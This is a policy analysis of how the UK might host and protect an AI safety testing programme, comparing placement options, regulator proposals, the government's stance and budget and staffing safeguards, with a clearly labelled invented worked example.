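| | Centre of government | Line department | Technical or standards agency | Separate statutory body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
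| Access to leaders | Direct, while the leader is interested | Through the department's minister | Through the agency's head, then a minister | Through formal advice and reports |
| Budget protection | Weak | Moderate, but rival programmes share the budget | Moderate, but the parent department sets the grant | Strong if the law lets it charge fees |
| Hiring and pay | Good at borrowing people for short periods | Ordinary civil service pay unless the Treasury agrees to more | Has technical careers and managers already | Can set its own pay if the law and the Treasury allow |
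| Independence from growth aims | Depends on what else the centre runs | Weak in a business or technology ministry | Better, unless the agency also promotes industry | Strong if the law gives it only a safety duty |
| Influence over other departments | Strong with the leader's backing | Weak outside its own field | Through standards that others adopt | Whatever powers the law gives |
| Exposure to a change of leader | Highest | High in reshuffles and reorganisations | Lower, though ministers can redirect it | Lowest, because closure usually needs a new law |

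### Access, money and staff

Access to the prime minister depends as much on who holds the office as on where the programme sits. Burnham admitted in November that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A successor who isn't persuaded could drop the post. A statutory adviser has a slower route to the prime minister, but a more dependable one if the government must explain in public why it rejects advice, as it must with Britain's climate committee.

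HM Treasury's spending rules apply to the Cabinet Office like any other department, so placing a programme at the centre of government doesn't protect its budget, though it may help the programme ask for money. 10 Downing Street said the autumn Budget's £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and public services was on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. A prime minister who takes an interest can secure extra money between reviews, but the next prime minister may not do the same.

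A line department can promise a programme money for the whole review period, although its managers can often move funds to something more urgent. An arm's-length body has its own accounts, so outsiders can see a cut, but its parent department usually still decides how much it gets. Parliament could let a statutory body charge AI companies a compulsory fee. This would be a safer source of income than selling tests, because a company that disliked its results couldn't stop paying.

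AISI paid its specialists well while it was part of DSIT, so a programme can do the same inside an ordinary department. The advantage of a technical agency is that its managers can judge technical work and its testers can be promoted without becoming policy officials. A new statutory body would need its own recruitment, finance and legal staff. If a 100-person institute had to add 12 such posts at £70,000 each, they would cost £840,000 a year, enough to employ about four specialists at £200,000 each.

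### Independence and influence

In a business or technology ministry, one minister usually answers for both safety and growth. When Kyle (2025) sent a parliamentary committee the final International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, in January 2025, his covering letter opened with the government's new plan to use AI to speed up economic growth. A member of another committee later told a minister that critics thought this plan favoured innovation over effective regulation, according to a transcript on the UK Parliament website. Moving the testers to the Cabinet Office doesn't remove the conflict between safety and growth, because the Cabinet Office also leads efforts to get departments to use AI.

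The coalition government's 2010 review of public bodies accepted that work could be done at arm's length from ministers if it was technical, needed political impartiality, or had to establish facts independently. AI testing arguably meets all three conditions.

Even a body with its own statute may have to promote growth. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a former Conservative minister opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to balance AI principles against their "existing duties on growth and innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A new AI regulator could easily acquire the same duties unless Parliament deliberately left them out.

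A central unit that hosts the programme can influence departments by providing a useful service as well as by giving orders. Narayan said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses in government computer systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These are the government's own figures. Departments had an obvious reason to cooperate because the service identified what they needed to fix.

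Line departments can at least call other ministries together. India's electronics and IT ministry set up a group for this purpose in April 2026, as Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports. India's financial, health and telecoms authorities have meanwhile produced their own AI measures, which vary in scope and enforceability.

A statutory body might have less influence over departments than its legal powers suggest. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but No 10 has promised only to review whether the new rules should cover government services. An AI regulator with a similar remit could block the sale of a dangerous model but have no say over how a welfare department used a permitted one.

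The survival records of American agencies suggest that a law helps a programme most when leaders change. Support from several parties may also help, and a programme can have that under any host. The Conservatives set up AISI and Labour kept it, and the former minister in the Lords counted it among the things Britain was doing well. AISI could lose this cross-party support if it became closely identified with one prime minister's campaign.

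### The case for a regulator separate from AISI

The most developed British proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of 11 MPs. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including undefined limits on acceptable risk and weak protection for whistleblowers. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI.

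The committee praised AISI but noted that it depends on companies to cooperate. A company can refuse to share a model before release, keep an incident secret, or release a model that AISI considers unsafe. Developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary of the report, they apply different safety thresholds, and each company judges whether its own systems meet them.

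These arguments support having a regulator. The committee's reason for keeping it apart from AISI seems to be mostly about accountability. Companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, how to challenge a decision and who acts when someone breaks a limit. The committee therefore divided the work in three:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk society should accept.
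- AISI gives them technical evidence.
- The regulator enforces the requirements. It could demand independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause risky training or testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

Suppose ministers ban the release of any model that will give an untrained person working instructions for a nerve agent. AISI tests a new model and gets such instructions in three of 200 attempts. The company got none in 100 attempts and wants to release the model on Friday. AISI can currently only report its findings. Under the committee's plan, the regulator could delay the release while the company challenged the order.

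The company might be honest, because if the true failure rate is 1.5%, there is a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts (0.985¹⁰⁰). The regulator would need staff who understand this, and ministers would have to say whether three failures in 200 attempts breaks the rule. The example suggests why the committee put missing definitions of acceptable risk first among its ten gaps, since a regulator can't enforce a limit that nobody has set.

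Under the plan, a legally independent regulator would also rely on evidence from a unit that the prime minister can reorganise. A minister who wanted to avoid a quarrel with an AI company could steer AISI towards testing something else. The regulator's power to demand independent verification would give it a second source of evidence, if there were enough qualified verifiers outside government and the AI companies.

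### The case for combining testing and enforcement

The Joint Committee on Human Rights came closest to proposing one body for everything. It wanted a new body to receive complaints, watch for harm, write codes of practice and impose sanctions. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said a single regulator should also "set policy", according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. This goes further than *Guardrails for growth*, which would leave ministers to decide which risks are acceptable.

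Speed and a shortage of experts are good reasons to put testing and enforcement in one body. Suppose a company provides a model 14 days before release and a full test takes 10 days. A separate regulator that needs another five days to understand the results will miss the release date. A combined body might need only two more days, because its enforcement staff could talk to the testers throughout. It would also avoid hiring two sets of specialists from the same small pool.

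Narayan's comparison of AISI with the factory inspectorate gives some support to this view, because the inspectors both visited mills and enforced the law.

Testers may learn less, however, once they can punish the companies they test. A company that now explains an odd result over the phone might answer only through its lawyers. A legal right of access would secure the model, but not this sort of help. Enforcement could also lead staff to prefer established tests, because a regulator has to defend its evidence against challenge. The dangers of a new model may only appear in an experiment that nobody has tried before. The Tony Blair Institute also opposed turning AISI into a regulator.

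California is considering another arrangement, in which state officials would set the safety standards, outside organisations would test the models, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom published these recommendations on the same day as *Guardrails for growth*. The state had already passed laws on independent verifiers and a public register of AI auditors. Using several verifiers would make the system less dependent on one institute. But if companies could choose their own verifier, they would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and the system's reliability would depend largely on how strictly the state enforced its standards for auditors' independence.

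### The government's position

The government had apparently not replied to *Guardrails for growth* by early December 2026. Governments normally reply to Commons committees within two months, so a reply would be due by about 18 January 2027.

The UK government's earlier statements on AI legislation differ. In January 2025 it agreed with another Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In a letter twenty months later, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

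Narayan was more sceptical at Labour's autumn conference, where he said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the data centres and energy to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can buy licences for its training material, and one that doesn't will usually face a civil claim from the copyright owners. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which worried the committee most.

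By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He announced amendments to the cyber security bill on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, which would partly close one of the ten gaps the committee identified. Burnham's statement on 30 November, 12 days after the committee reported, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risk, but didn't mention a British regulator. The committee had warned ministers not to let the pursuit of an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

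### Arrangements that create ownership under any host

A government can start by appointing a senior responsible owner for the programme before this argument is settled, and publishing the appointment letter, as the Treasury already does for large projects. The letter should state how much of the week the official will spend on the programme, how much money they can spend without further approval, and who takes over if the post falls vacant. Without these details the title may mean little, as it did in American agencies where the chief AI officer already had another senior job.

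The programme also needs its own budget line, set for several years, with an allowance for rising costs. If the budget stays at £12 million a year while costs rise by 3% annually, the same work will cost £13.1 million in the fourth year. The £1.1 million shortfall is the cost of about seven posts at £150,000 each.

Some of the staff should be permanent officials who know how government works, and others specialists from AI companies on fixed terms. The specialists' contracts should end at different times, because the programme could otherwise lose most of its technical skill at once.

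Other departments need a practical reason to keep the programme. Narayan announced in October that the culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work together on containing AI agents that go wrong. A stronger agreement would also name an official in each organisation and list the decisions that official can't make until the test results arrive.

Those users should also have a duty to respond. A department could have 30 days to accept a finding, reject it with reasons or ask for another test. If the finding is secret, the department could reply in confidence and publish only how many findings it had accepted and rejected. A minister can impose this duty by instruction, but the next minister can withdraw it the same way.

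Regular reports to Parliament make it harder for a programme to fade unnoticed. AISI gave evidence beside senior officials in October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But hearings depend on a committee's interest, and most Commons committees are set up to examine a particular department. The business committee's formal job is to examine the business department, while AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. The programme should therefore report on a fixed date to a named committee, or to whichever committee takes over the subject, so that MPs would notice if a report didn't arrive.

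The last arrangement is a handover plan, which officials should write before anyone expects to need it. It would name the department that takes over and list the programme's staff contracts, security clearances, computing accounts and agreements with AI companies. The company agreements need particular care because a company that made its agreement with one department might treat that department's abolition as a chance to renegotiate.

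These safeguards could also keep a poor programme running. A duty to respond can be reduced to filling in a form that nobody reads, and a protected budget can pay for tests that no longer produce much useful information. An independent review every four years, with closure as a real option, would give ministers a fair way to end a programme that was no longer useful.

### An invented programme loses its minister and its department

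The figures in this example are invented. A technology ministry employs 60 people to test AI models before other departments buy them. Each post costs £150,000 a year and computing costs another £3 million, so the programme needs £12 million a year, or £48 million over four years. Its founding minister resigns after 18 months, and the prime minister abolishes the ministry after 30 months.

Suppose first that the programme depends on the minister's support. Its money comes from a fund the minister allocates each year. All 60 staff have two-year contracts that began on the same day, and departments submit models because the minister asked them to. The minister resigns when the contracts have six months left. The successor wants to review the programme before committing money, so the director can't offer anyone a renewal.

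If half the staff find other jobs, 30 people remain at the end of the second year. They can test only half as many models, so the successor reasonably cuts the budget to £6 million. Six months later the ministry closes, and two other departments each assume the other will take the testers. By then some departments have stopped submitting models because the person who asked them to has been gone for a year.

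Suppose that the same programme began with all the arrangements. Thirty staff have permanent posts, and the other 30 have contracts that end in groups of ten, one group each year. One group's contracts end within six months of the minister's resignation. If half of that group leaves, the programme loses five people instead of 30. The ministry can't cut the programme's four-year budget line without the Treasury's consent, so the director can recruit replacements before the new minister has formed a view.

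The new minister may still want the money for something else. But the welfare, health and border departments have agreed not to sign large AI contracts until they receive a test report. Cutting the programme would delay their purchases, so their officials now have a reason to defend it. Meanwhile, the senior responsible owner can keep approving tests and chasing departments for replies.

When the ministry closes, the programme has 18 months of funding left, worth £18 million. Because this money has its own budget line, the Treasury can transfer all of it to the new host. Otherwise, it would be part of a larger budget, and officials from the successor departments would have to negotiate over the testers' share.

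The handover plan mostly saves time. If testing stops for three months while the new host arranges computing and security clearances, the government pays £2.25 million in staff costs for very little work. If the plan reduces the gap to two weeks, the cost falls to about £350,000. A shorter gap also makes the programme less likely to miss the release of an important model.

Authority is harder to transfer than money or people. If departments submit models only because the former technology minister told them to, nobody can be sure the instruction still applies. The rule is more likely to survive if it is written into something outside the ministry from the start, such as the Treasury's conditions for approving large AI purchases. The next report to Parliament can then list any department that has ignored it.

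These events would have had different effects if the programme had been placed elsewhere. If the testers had belonged to a technical agency, the agency would have moved to a new parent ministry when the old one was abolished, but the testers would have kept their managers, contracts and laboratory. If the programme had sat at the centre of government, its founding minister might have been the prime minister, and both losses could have come in the same week. A statutory body would have kept its legal powers through both, though the new minister could have appointed a less energetic chair when the old one's term ended.

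None of the arrangements would protect the programme from a prime minister who openly wanted to close it. The government could withdraw the Treasury condition and let the budget line expire after four years. But the arrangements would make the programme slower to close, and a minister would have to explain the decision to a parliamentary committee and to three departments with contracts waiting.
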